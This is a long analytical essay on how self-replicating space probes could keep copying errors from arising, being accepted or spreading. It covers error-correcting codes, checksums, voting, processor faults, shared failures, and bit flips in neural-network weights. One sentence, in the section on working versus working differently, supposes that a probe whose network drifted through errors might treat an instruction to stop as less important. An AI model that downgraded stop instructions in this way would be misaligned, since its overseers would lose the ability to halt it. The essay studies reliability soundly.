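Thirteen versions of the blueprint contain 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. The densest memory that Armstrong and Sandberg consider reasonably imaginable is a diamond that uses carbon-12 and carbon-13 atoms as zeros and ones and holds 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits per gram. All thirteen versions would weigh about a quarter of a nanogram in that form and about 14 nanograms at the density of DNA, which is still negligible for a 30-gram replicator.

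Ellery and Eiben point out that storing whole versions is also a wasteful way to correct errors. One alternative they list, the BCH code, adds check bits that are used to locate and repair errors. In a block of up to 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 bits, correcting any e wrong bits takes at most m × e extra bits. A blueprint of 10<sup>12</sup> bits fits into a block with m = 40, so correcting one more error takes at most 40 more bits. With an average of 10<sup>−3</sup> errors per copy, the chance of 22 or more in the same copy is about 9 × 10<sup>−88</sup>. A code that corrects 21 errors therefore keeps λ below 0.01 even for 10<sup>85</sup> copies, using at most 840 extra bits.

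This is much less than even an optimistic estimate from a commenter under *intelligence or evolution*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, who suggested that preventing every future mutation might take 0.001% more storage, or ten million bits for this blueprint. But the 840-bit code depends on errors being scattered. A scratch that damaged a few dozen neighbouring bits would be more than it could correct, whereas a probe with three separate copies of the blueprint could lose an entire copy and still recover it. A real design would probably use both the code and separate copies.

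One reader discussing *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* wrote that with deep enough error-correcting codes "there will likely be no errors before the end of the universe". Someone replied that the chance of an error is "absolutely zero". The calculation supports only the first claim, because it shows that an error is unlikely but still possible.

### Rejecting bad copies

A probe can also detect errors without correcting them. It stores a checksum of b bits with the blueprint, recomputes it from every new copy, and replaces any copy that does not match. Freitas and Merkle describe a version in which the check works as an activation key. If the key is wrong, all further construction stops, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

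A check of b bits has 2<sup>b</sup> possible values, so a randomly scrambled blueprint matches it by chance with probability 2<sup>−b</sup>. In the worked example, 10<sup>11</sup> unprotected copies include about 10<sup>8</sup> corrupted ones. A 32-bit check would miss about one in 4.3 billion of these, so the expected number that get through, λ, is about 0.02. This supports Wiley's suggestion that a simple checksum might be enough, at least for one probe per star. With a thousand spare probes for each star, about 23 corrupted blueprints would get through, so the check would need to be longer.

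The check would not need to be much longer. Suppose probes make 10<sup>85</sup> copies and each one takes a million failed attempts, leaving 10<sup>91</sup> corrupted blueprints to catch. A 300-bit check would let through about five of them. With 303 bits the expected number falls below one, and with 320 it is about 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Each extra bit halves λ, so ten more bits make up for a thousandfold increase in the number of copies. As with voting, the protection needed grows with the logarithm of N. Computer security already routinely uses 512-bit checks.

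These figures hold only if a damaged file can pass the check just by luck. A plain sum of the numbers in the file doesn't meet that condition, because two changes that cancel out leave the total the same. Encryption can help. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* endorses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt a replicator's instructions so that flipping one bit scrambles the entire decrypted output. If the check is inside the encrypted file, any damage turns both the blueprint and the check into noise, and they will match only by luck.

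All of these figures assume that faults are independent and that the machinery doing the voting and checking works. They also cover only errors in the blueprint. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that probes could deteriorate "without a single bit being changed", because machines cut, weld and solder with limited accuracy, and a badly made machine may make worse ones. In Kowald's toy model, each generation works 95% as well as the one before, and replication stops when performance falls to 10% of the original, after about 45 generations.

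The decline in this model depends only on lineage depth, not on N. Probes that filled the Galaxy in 37 doublings would finish before they broke down, although the later generations would replicate very slowly. Probes that moved five light-years at a time would never get more than 225 light-years from home. Kowald accepts that accurate enough manufacturing would prevent the decline, as it does in living cells, but argues that builders with limited lifespans would have no reason to make it that accurate. This argument depends on what the builders want, and a civilization that wanted to reach the whole Galaxy would have a reason to improve the accuracy.

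### If copying never ends

With a fixed μ and endless copying, λ grows without limit, so an error is certain sooner or later.

Ellery and Eiben accept that copying errors will arise in their own design, "later rather than sooner", if the population grows beyond any limit on the number of generations. They propose setting such a limit with a counter modelled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times ordinary human cells can divide. The probes would protect the counter by voting. If each probe made two copies and the counter stopped replication after 40 generations, there would be about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> copies in total, and N would be finite again.

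With thirteen versions, the expected number of errors, λ, reaches one only after 6 × 10<sup>89</sup> copies, thousands of times more than the upper bound on everything probes could ever build in the reachable universe.

Endless copying does not make an error certain if μ keeps falling. Let μ<sub>n</sub> be the chance of an error in the nth copy. Then λ is the sum μ<sub>1</sub> + μ<sub>2</sub> + μ<sub>3</sub> + …, and what matters is whether this sum converges, which means that it stays below some finite number however many terms one adds. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two basic results in probability theory, describe what happens:

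- If the sum converges, then with probability one there will only ever be a finite number of errors.
- If the sum grows without limit and the errors are independent, then with probability one there will be infinitely many.

When the sum converges, the number of errors is finite but could still be one or more. There is also some chance of no errors, provided that no single copy is certain to go wrong.

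Even if μ keeps falling, an error may still be certain if copying continues forever. Suppose that the first copy has the unprotected error rate of 10<sup>−3</sup> and the nth copy has a rate of 10<sup>−3</sup>/n. The sum of these rates, λ, grows without limit, so an error is eventually certain, but λ is only 0.2 after 10<sup>85</sup> copies and reaches one after about 10<sup>434</sup>. If the rate falls as 10<sup>−3</sup>/n<sup>2</sup> instead, λ never exceeds 0.0017, and there is a 99.8% chance that endless copying never produces an error.

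### How fast the number of backups must grow

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, applied this reasoning to a different danger, the loss of every copy of something. They assume that each backup has the same chance, q, of being lost in each period, independently of the others, and that new copies of the survivors quickly replace the lost ones. With n backups, the chance of losing all of them in a given period is q<sup>n</sup>. If n never changes, this risk is the same in every period, so total loss is certain eventually.

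If n grows, survival for ever becomes possible, and Sandberg and Armstrong prove that logarithmic growth can be enough. Their condition is that the number of backups at time t is log<sub>a</sub>(t), the logarithm of t to the base a, with a between 1 and 1/q. The chance of losing everything at time t is then

q<sup>log<sub>a</sub>(t)</sup> = t<sup>−b</sup>, where b = log(1/q) / log(a)

The sum of t<sup>−b</sup> over all t converges only if b is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/q. If a is larger, the number of backups still increases forever, but too slowly to prevent the loss.

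Suppose that each backup has a one in ten chance of being lost in any century. Then a must be less than 10. If a is the square root of 10, the rule is to keep two backups in the 10th century, four in the 100th and twenty in the ten-billionth, rounding up in between. The chance of losing every backup in century t is at most 1/t<sup>2</sup>, and the chance that at least one backup always survives from the 10th century on is at least 90%. Someone who always kept twenty backups would eventually lose them all, though on average only after 10<sup>20</sup> centuries.

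Keeping up this growth takes little more work than replacing losses. Sandberg and Armstrong give the long-run rate of copying as 1/q, which looks like a slip because it treats q as the fraction of backups that survives. If q is the fraction lost, the survivors have to multiply by about 1/(1 − q) in each period. Their argument only requires the rate to be bounded, which it is under either formula.

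Probes could protect their blueprints in a similar way, by adding versions as the population grows. In the worked example, they could store three versions for the first 10<sup>14</sup> copies, five until the total reached 10<sup>28</sup>, and two more for each further factor of 10<sup>14</sup>. The first stage would contribute 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> to λ, the second 10<sup>−4</sup>, and each later stage at most 0.4 times as much as the one before. Even over infinitely many copies, λ would stay below 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, so the chance of any error ever occurring would be less than one in 2,000. A probe could not know the size of the whole population, but it could keep track of its own generation number. If every probe made two copies, adding two versions every 46 generations would be enough.

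In practice, physical limits would end the process. Sandberg and Armstrong note that the number of copies cannot grow faster than the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light, and that the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually stops even this growth. Matter that can store information may also not last forever.

Sandberg and Armstrong also consider backups that do not fail independently. If half of the backups always fail or survive together, about twice as many are needed for the same protection, so the number required still grows logarithmically. They expect the main risk in practice to be faults that affect every copy, including errors in the system that finds and replaces lost copies. Having several independent systems for this would help. They conclude that adding copies beyond a certain point brings no further advantage.

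## Realistic error rates and faults that strike many copies together

Voting among thirteen stored copies of the blueprint gives a residual error rate, μ, of about 10<sup>−90</sup>, assuming that each bit has a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of going wrong and that faults are independent. Organizations that run thousands of computers have measured how often their machines corrupt data, and their results make the assumed error rate per bit look much more realistic than the assumption of independence.

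### Stored data and memory

In 2007 the particle physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes of data to 3,000 machines over six months. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage, reports that 128 megabytes were permanently corrupted, or about one byte in 800 million. CERN found only 500 separate errors, so each one corrupted about a quarter of a megabyte on average. The 97 petabytes would fill about 780,000 blueprints of 125 gigabytes, the size in the earlier worked example, so at most one blueprint in about 1,600 would contain an error. This is close to the rate assumed in that example, which was one faulty copy in a thousand without protection.

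The clustering of the errors is a bigger problem. The errors occurred on only 100 of the 3,000 machines, whereas 500 errors scattered at random would have hit about 460. Some machines were evidently much more error-prone than others, and a probe that kept all its versions on a bad one would lose much of the benefit of voting.

Error correction makes memory errors rare. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 50,000 radiation-induced errors per billion device-hours for one type of unprotected memory, and says that error-correcting codes reduce this by a factor of 1,000. A million protected devices would still have about 440 errors a year.

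### Processors that miscalculate

A processor can also give a wrong answer without any sign of trouble, which engineers call silent data corruption. Earlier researchers mostly blamed radiation, which occasionally flips a bit in a healthy chip. In 2021 Google and Facebook drew attention to another cause, chips with small defects that had passed the manufacturer's tests.

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines at Google. A core is one of the units in a processor that carry out instructions. Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook, now Meta, and found hundreds of faulty processors. One core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1<sup>52</sup> right. This mistake caused a program to treat some files as empty and skip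 them, so they went missing from a database.

More recent estimates are that around one chip in a thousand is defective. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, found between 318 and 1,857 defective chips per million on 11 computing platforms at Google. The median rate for known defective processors was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. For defective chips that train AI models, it was one every 45 days. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation.

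Engineers have since measured the problem in AI training clusters, where thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on the same calculation for weeks. Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance for *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026) and caught 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure in training.

That is one incident per 1.9 million hours. Google's figures imply a similar rate. If one chip in a thousand is defective and a defective chip makes a mistake every 1,220 hours, the chips together produce one wrong output per 1.2 million chip-hours. The two companies counted different things, so the close agreement is partly luck, but about one error per million chip-hours seems a reasonable estimate for current hardware.

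A probe would be more exposed to wear and radiation than a data centre. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that 40% of the faults did not appear until about a year after installation, which they attribute to wear. A probe's processors may have to last for centuries. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) says that transient faults cause comparatively few silent errors on Earth, but that radiation may become more important if companies put data centres in space.

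These measurements only partly support Wiley, who wrote that undetected and uncorrected memory errors are negligible worldwide and that copying and transmitting files is just as reliable. Errors occur in only a minute share of the times computers refresh or copy a bit. But the number of errors also matters, and CERN alone found 500. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory that error correction had missed.

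More seriously, Wiley's argument leaves out processors. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of the faults they studied, because error correction protects it. Many of a processor's calculating circuits lack this protection, and a probe needs them to copy its blueprint, check the copy and build from it.

### An estimate of μ

Suppose that copying a blueprint takes an hour of processor time, and that any silent error in that hour spoils the copy. At one such error per 1.2 million hours, a probe that relied on a single processor would have a μ of about 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. An expansion of 10<sup>11</sup> copies, enough for one probe per star in the Galaxy, would then produce about 80,000 errors.

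If three processors do the work separately and take a majority vote, at least two have to fail in the same hour. If they fail independently, μ is about

3 × (8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>

The expected number of errors, λ, is then 0.2. With five processors, μ is about 5 × 10<sup>−18</sup> and λ is 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. These figures are probably too high, because faulty processors would also have to produce the same wrong answer to win the vote. So probes with chips no better than today's might fill the Galaxy without an error, provided the chips fail independently.

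### When safeguards fail together

Let s be the chance, for each copy, of a shared fault that gets past every safeguard. The residual error rate is then roughly

μ ≈ μ<sub>independent</sub> + s

Voting reduces only the first term. In the earlier example, three stored versions gave a μ of 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> and thirteen gave 1.7 × 10<sup>−90</sup>. If s is 10<sup>−12</sup>, μ is 10<sup>−12</sup> in both cases, so the ten extra versions do not reduce it.

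A flaw in the copy checker is an obvious shared fault. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes processors at Alibaba that computed checksums wrongly. An error like this wastes some time if it makes a probe reject a good copy, but makes the check useless if it lets bad copies pass.

Another danger is using the same hardware to do the work and to check it. In Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*, Hochschild recalls a core at Google that encrypted data wrongly, so that only the same core could decrypt it. An engineer who tested that core by encrypting a file, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original would have found no fault. A probe should therefore check each copy on a different processor from the one that made it.

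Even separate processors may share a manufacturing defect if they come from the same production line. Suppose that one batch in a million has a defect that makes every chip give the same wrong answer at the same time, once every 1,220 hours. Five voting processors from that batch would all produce the same error, so the vote would not catch it. This adds about 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> to μ, or 80 errors among 10<sup>11</sup> copies. Taking chips from different batches would remove most of this risk, but a design defect would still affect them all.

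Radiation can damage all the stored versions at once. Suppose that one copying event in a million happens during a burst that raises the chance that any given bit is wrong from 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> in every version. With three versions of a 10<sup>12</sup>-bit blueprint, the vote would get about three bits wrong, so nearly every copy made during a burst would be faulty and μ would be about 10<sup>−6</sup>. Seven versions would reduce μ to about 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, because the burst flips different bits in different versions.

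Extra versions would not help if something damaged the same part of all of them. In the densest memory considered earlier, thirteen versions would fit into a cube about four thousandths of a millimetre across. They weigh so little that a probe could easily keep them in separate places, which would be much safer.

An error can also occur before the probe computes the checksum. If a faulty processor changes the blueprint and the probe then computes a new checksum from the altered file, that file will pass every later check. To avoid this, each probe could compare its copies with the original builders' checksum and never replace it. If the stored checksum became corrupted, the probe would reject good copies. That might stop the line from replicating, but it would not produce mutants.

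### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The builders might try to protect the checking software with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run, and the majority answer is used. This works best if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers each write a version from the same requirements. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, says that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence was false for the problem they had set.

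Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the mistakes in more detail. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because some parts of the problem were hard for every team. They also thought that small differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent these shared failures.

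Separate programs still have some value. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* says that this value depends on how independent their failures are, and even partial independence helps. Programs also cost less to write than they used to. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with large language models to produce many versions cheaply. But ten programs from the same model may well share mistakes, so counting them as ten independent programs would overstate the protection.

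### Shared flaws that create no variation

A shared flaw can ruin an expansion without causing any evolution. If the original blueprint contains a navigation mistake, every probe inherits it, and all of them may miss their targets. The probes are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. The mistake also adds nothing to μ, because it was copied correctly.

A flaw in the original checking program can be just as universal and have the opposite effect. Suppose the program accepts every file, whatever its contents. Every probe would inherit the same broken program and fail to catch random copying errors, which differ from probe to probe. In the worked example, μ would rise to the unprotected rate of 10<sup>−3</sup>. If the flaw arose later in a single probe, only that probe's descendants would lose their protection.

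Real processors have faults of both kinds. The core at Facebook gave the same wrong answer every time it repeated certain calculations. If every probe had a processor with that fault, they would all make the same mistake. Lei and colleagues repeated one calculation about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The result was usually right, but the errors took three forms: a value close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. Probes that all had the same defect as that GPU could still come to differ.

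Some faults depend on the surroundings. Mitra and colleagues note that a defective chip may make a mistake at one temperature or voltage and not at another. A design flaw that appeared only in hot conditions would alter only the copies made close to a star, so the probes would vary even though they all had the same flaw.

### Inheritance outside the blueprint

Freitas and Merkle discuss Phoenix and Yudkowsky's example of a defective robot arm that builds arms with the same defect. None of these checks catches this defect. If it passes down the generations, it counts towards μ.

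Whether such a defect persists depends on how much of it each arm passes on. If the first arm is 1 millimetre too long and each arm passes on half of its extra length, the next arm is 0.5 millimetres too long, the one after that 0.25 millimetres, and the defect soon disappears. If each arm also adds a fresh error of 0.01 millimetres, the extra length settles at 0.02 millimetres. But if each arm passes on its whole error, the defect lasts forever, and fresh errors accumulate on top of it.

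The builders could prevent this by making the machine measure each part against an outside standard instead of its own arm. The wavelength of light emitted by a particular kind of atom would work, since it is the same in every planetary system. The measuring instrument could still be faulty, but the probe would not need to inherit its unit of length from its parent.

Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that even a beneficial defect of this kind would make very little difference to reproduction. In his example, a microscopic machine's arm fails to pick up one carbon atom when it builds the next arm, and the new arm has the same fault. Because it needs one atom fewer, the machine copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000.

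That is an advantage of one part in a hundred million, or one extra generation for the faulty machines in every hundred million. Selection this weak would hardly matter. After 13,000 generations of unrestricted doubling, about as many as it takes to cross the Galaxy in short hops, the faulty machines would be only about 0.01% more numerous than if they had no advantage.

Yudkowsky chose these numbers for a machine that places atoms one at a time. In a larger factory, a worn cutting tool might make every wall slightly thin and save 1% of the building time, enough for one extra generation in every hundred. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a heritable defect can have little effect on reproduction, but not that every such defect does.

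Kowald's toy model is at the pessimistic extreme, with replication stopping after about 45 generations. The model assumes a 5% loss of function per generation, and Kowald says that too little is known about self-replicating machines to make a realistic model.

With a loss of 0.1% per generation, replication would last about 2,300 generations, and with 0.01% it would last about 23,000. Probes that crossed the Galaxy in 13,000 short hops could tolerate a loss of about 0.018% per hop.

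The probes in Kowald's model also decline without evolving, because every probe in a given generation has lost the same amount of function. If the losses varied and probes passed on their own quality, which the model doesn't include, the better-made probes would replicate faster and might partly offset the decline.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very low calculated probability is only as trustworthy as the argument behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, using the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, as a test case. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, that is the chance if the argument is sound. But the theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake.

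The full probability has two parts:

P(error) = P(error if sound) × P(sound) + P(error if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose that the voting calculation gives a μ of 10<sup>−90</sup>, but the builders think there is a 1% chance that a shared fault has made the real rate 10<sup>−9</sup>. At that rate, 10<sup>11</sup> copies would have 100 errors on average, and at least one would be practically certain. The overall chance of an error is therefore about 1%, and it would still be about 1% if the calculated rate were 10<sup>−900</sup>.

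There is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance that a fault affecting the whole expansion causes around a hundred. The expected number of errors is therefore 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the builders put that into the formula for independent errors, they would get a 63% chance of at least one error, when the chance is really about 1%.

Some mistakes in the calculation would matter much less. If the ways voting can fail had been miscounted, the real rate might be 10<sup>−88</sup> instead of 10<sup>−90</sup>, which is just as safe. The 1% must therefore be the credence that there is a mistake large enough to raise μ by about 80 powers of ten. A shared fault missing from the model could easily raise it that much.

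An estimated error rate can be far too low if it leaves out a major cause, as happened with silent data corruption in processors. Dixit and colleagues write that studies in which engineers deliberately injected faults had put the rate at about one device in a million, but Facebook found one in a thousand. The earlier models dealt mainly with radiation and left out a more important cause, faults that arise in the chips themselves. The discrepancy came from that omission, not from a miscalculation of radiation's effects.

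The builders can reduce their credence in a hidden fault by testing. If the real rate were 10<sup>−9</sup>, they would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of making ten billion trial copies without an error. If all ten billion had no errors, their credence in that rate should fall from 1% to about one in two million.

Using checks with different designs should also help. Lei and colleagues compared several methods on eight GPUs that had made silent errors. The manufacturer's tests found two of them. No single method found all eight, but the methods in Lei's system together did. If one checking system has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a different system has a 10% chance of a matching flaw when the first is flawed, the chance that both have it is one in a thousand. It would be one in ten thousand if each system had an independent 1% chance, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to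 assume independence.

Testing can confirm an error rate only if the rate is fairly high. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests cannot show that software is reliable enough for uses where lives depend on it. They add that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the low failure rates those uses require.

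Probe builders would have the same difficulty. If the real rate were 10<sup>−11</sup>, ten billion trial copies would have a 90% chance of showing no errors, so a clean result would be weak evidence against that rate. The Galaxy-wide expansion would still have one error on average. Ruling out 10<sup>−11</sup> as firmly as 10<sup>−9</sup> would take a trillion trial copies, ten times as many as the expansion itself. The builders might manage that by copying only the blueprint, without building probes, but this would not test the robot arm.

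## How many errors leave a working probe that passes them on

An uncorrected error matters for evolution only if the altered probe still works, replicates and passes the error on to its copies. The viable fraction, v, is the share of errors that meet these conditions, and an expansion produces Nμv viable variants on average.

An error in the description of the copier may produce a probe that flies well but never reproduces. Probes that relied on a single present-day processor would make about 80,000 errors while filling the Galaxy. If v, the fraction of errors that produce viable variants, were one in a thousand, about 80 of those errors would do so. If v were one in a million, probably none would.

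### Brittle designs and stillborn copies

Freitas and Merkle argue that v should be very small for an engineered machine. They draw on Yudkowsky, who points out that organisms are easy to modify by small changes because they evolved that way. A human designer makes large jumps instead, and the result tends to contain precise patterns that break easily. Freitas and Merkle conclude that random physical errors would be unlikely to turn such a machine into another working design, let alone a better one, and they want builders to aim for this brittleness.

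They give no figure for v, and their argument doesn't cover replicators designed by evolutionary algorithms, which develop a design through small changes much like copying errors. They also quote Yudkowsky asking whether anyone has audited the design against likely errors. Such an audit could put an upper limit on v. If the builders simulated a million randomly chosen errors and none left a working probe, they could be 95% confident that v was below about three in a million.

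Tipler's proposal, as Wiley reports it, would make every mutated probe stillborn, meaning a v of zero. But the method Wiley suggests, a checksum, reduces μ rather than v, because μ counts only the errors that all checks have missed. In the earlier example, a 32-bit check let through about 0.02 corrupted blueprints in a Galaxy-wide expansion. Repeating the same check would not lower that number, because a file that matches its checksum by luck will match it every time. It would therefore be wrong to reduce v by a factor of 4.3 billion for the same check and get 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> corrupted blueprints.

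The activation key that Freitas and Merkle describe belongs in μ for the same reason. Wiley also expects a highly intelligent parent to notice when one of its offspring is severely abnormal, and that safeguard belongs in μ too. Then v depends only on whether an altered blueprint works when nothing stops the probe from using it.

### Random changes to working programs

Software is a convenient test of the claim that designed things are brittle. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 programs, 14 of them production software. They copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code, or instructions in the lower-level assembly code. They made at least 200 variants of each program with each kind of change, then ran the variants through the program's tests. They altered only code that the tests used, because changes elsewhere would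 have passed automatically.

On average, 36.8% of the variants passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Weak tests explain only part of this. For four small sorting programs whose tests covered all of their code, an average of 26.7% of the variants still passed. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 passing variants of one sorting program by hand and found that all 35 sorted correctly. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reached the same conclusion with a different tool and programs in another language.

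The share of variants that pass depends on what counts as working. When Schulte and colleagues required only that a sorting program compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of variants passed. The equivalent test for a probe is whether it replicates. This test is demanding because the probe has to mine, manufacture, launch and navigate, but a probe that had lost its telescopes or its radio would still pass.

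These experiments rearranged code that programmers had already written. A flipped bit can produce an instruction that makes no sense where it appears, so v may be lower for bit flips in compact code.

Researchers can test replication directly in Avida, a computer system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions. With 26 instructions to choose from, there are 26<sup>8</sup>, or about 209 billion, such programs. Only 914 of them, about one in 228 million, could replicate.

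v differs from that density because a copying error starts from a program that already works. Each eight-instruction program has 200 neighbours that differ from it in one instruction. All but 20 of the 914 replicators have a neighbour that also replicates. If the replicators were scattered at random, fewer than one in a million would have one.

C G and colleagues sorted the replicators into 41 clusters, each linked by single-instruction changes. Joining n programs into one cluster takes at least n − 1 links, so there are at least 914 − 41 = 873 links. Each link joins two programs, so the average replicator has at least 1.9 replicators among its 200 neighbours. For these programs, v is at least about 1%, which is about two million times the density of replicators among random programs.

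This result weakens Yudkowsky's explanation. The 914 programs came from an exhaustive search and had never evolved, yet nearly all of them could change in some way and still replicate.

However, Avida makes replication easy. One instruction copies the next part of the program and another splits off the offspring, while a probe's blueprint has to describe mines and factories. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports 58 replicators among a billion random programs of 15 instructions, and notes that replicators would be very easy to find if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in". *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) also says that the density of replicators depends on the instruction set. So neither that density nor the 1% carries over directly to probes.

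The density of replicators among random programs is useful for estimating how often an encrypted blueprint would survive an error, because the error makes the decrypted file effectively random. C G and colleagues calculate that an eight-instruction replicator contains 5.9 instructions' worth of information, or about 28 bits, and that roughly one random program in 2<sup>28</sup> has this information. A probe would need far more, but even if only a million bits had to be right, a scrambled file would work with probability 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−300,000</sup>.

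So v is effectively zero for errors in an encrypted file, even without any check. Von Neumann's copier only duplicates symbols, so it never has to decrypt the file. If a probe decrypted and re-encrypted its blueprint, errors made in between could be passed on unless they broke the design.

### Numbers and neural networks

Much of a probe's blueprint would consist of numbers, and many errors in numbers are too small to matter. Suppose the blueprint stores each length as a 32-bit whole number of nanometres, and the probe's tools are accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. Flipping any of the 14 lowest bits changes the length by less than that, so nearly half of single-bit errors in a length would make no noticeable difference. Flipping the highest bit, however, would change the length by more than two metres.

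A trained neural network is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. If such a network controls the probe, its weights could easily take up most of the blueprint.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights. They tested the models on 13 tasks, with ten flips for each question. Some flips changed a stored weight, and others changed a value the model was computing. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task.

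Most of the harm in this average seems to come from a few flips, rather than a little from every flip. Computers usually store weights in a form of scientific notation, in which an exponent sets the size of the number. On one task, a flip in the highest exponent bit lowered accuracy to 63%, while flips in every other position left it at 80% or more. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 0.5, which becomes about 10<sup>38</sup> in one common format if that bit flips.

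Ko and colleagues also measured how often such a flip ruins a model. They ran 100 trials of a model with a billion weights, with an average of 1.5 flips of the highest exponent bit per trial, and in ten trials the model did little better than guessing. With an average of 0.15 flips, this happened in one trial out of 100. Both results amount to about seven failures per hundred flips, so even the most dangerous kind of flip usually left the model working.

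These counts are small, and more than 99% of the flips would have hit temporary values instead of weights. A probe's copies would not inherit errors in temporary values. A wrong weight stays wrong in every later calculation, and Huang and colleagues found that errors in weights did more harm than errors in temporary values when a model had to write a long answer.

Ko and colleagues nonetheless call language models highly fragile, because a model with 8 billion weights did no better than chance once one bit in a billion was wrong. That is a much harsher test than a single copying error, since the same rate in their smaller model means about 2,500 wrong bits at once.

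The number format also makes a large difference. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small model whose weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent to corrupt. Each trial flipped up to about 300,000 bits. The model failed badly in 26 trials, but in most of the others it predicted text about as well as usual.

A network can tolerate errors because it spreads most of its abilities over many weights that each contribute little, whereas in compact code a single instruction may be the only one that does a particular job. Some networks also leave many of their weights idle. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parts for any given input. When Huang and colleagues tested one, errors in its weights lowered its accuracy on one task by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for a related model that uses all of its weights.

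Freitas and Merkle's argument is therefore weakest for a probe run by a trained network. Training improves a network through a long series of small adjustments, so its history is more like an evolved organism's than a designed machine's.

Some forms of fault tolerance would make v higher. Ko and colleagues' method, RangeGuard, detects when an error has moved a number out of its proper range and replaces the number with a standard value from that range. It leaves smaller errors uncorrected. This keeps a model running, but a blueprint needs exact correction. If a probe used RangeGuard while copying its blueprint, the method would turn errors that might have been fatal into small changes that the probe's descendants could inherit.

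### Working is not the same as working differently

Most altered programs that pass their tests would not differ in ways that selection could act on. Of the 35 sorting variants that Schulte and colleagues examined, 12 differed from the original only in the spacing of their output, and ten differed in internal values that had no effect on the result. Such changes in a probe would count towards v because the probe still replicates and passes them on, but they would not affect what it does.

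Useful changes do occur. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and, for each program, made 5,000 variants that still passed the ordinary tests. In eight of the programs, at least one of the 5,000 variants happened to fix the bug, even though none of those tests checked for it. But undoing a planted bug may be much easier than gaining a new ability.

Errors in a network can change its behaviour without stopping it from working. After a bit flip, one model that Huang and colleagues tested sometimes answered in Chinese instead of English. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists drift in meaning as a possible result of such errors, alongside incoherent output and sudden failure. A probe whose judgement had drifted slightly might still mine and build, but treat an instruction to stop as less important.

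Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random changes can make a network better at a task. They slightly altered every weight in models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the greater the share of random changes that improved its score on a given task, usually at the expense of other tasks. They concluded that specialist models for many different tasks lie close to the original model. They matched standard training methods on many tasks by keeping the best 50 of 5,000 altered models and combining their answers by vote.

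Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* but explained them differently. They left the weights unchanged and gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some words over others. Selecting the best versions and having them vote raised the score on one mathematics test from 63% to 81%, compared with 75% when they altered all the weights. They argue that the gains come from varied answers, selection and voting, and don't require specialists near the original weights.

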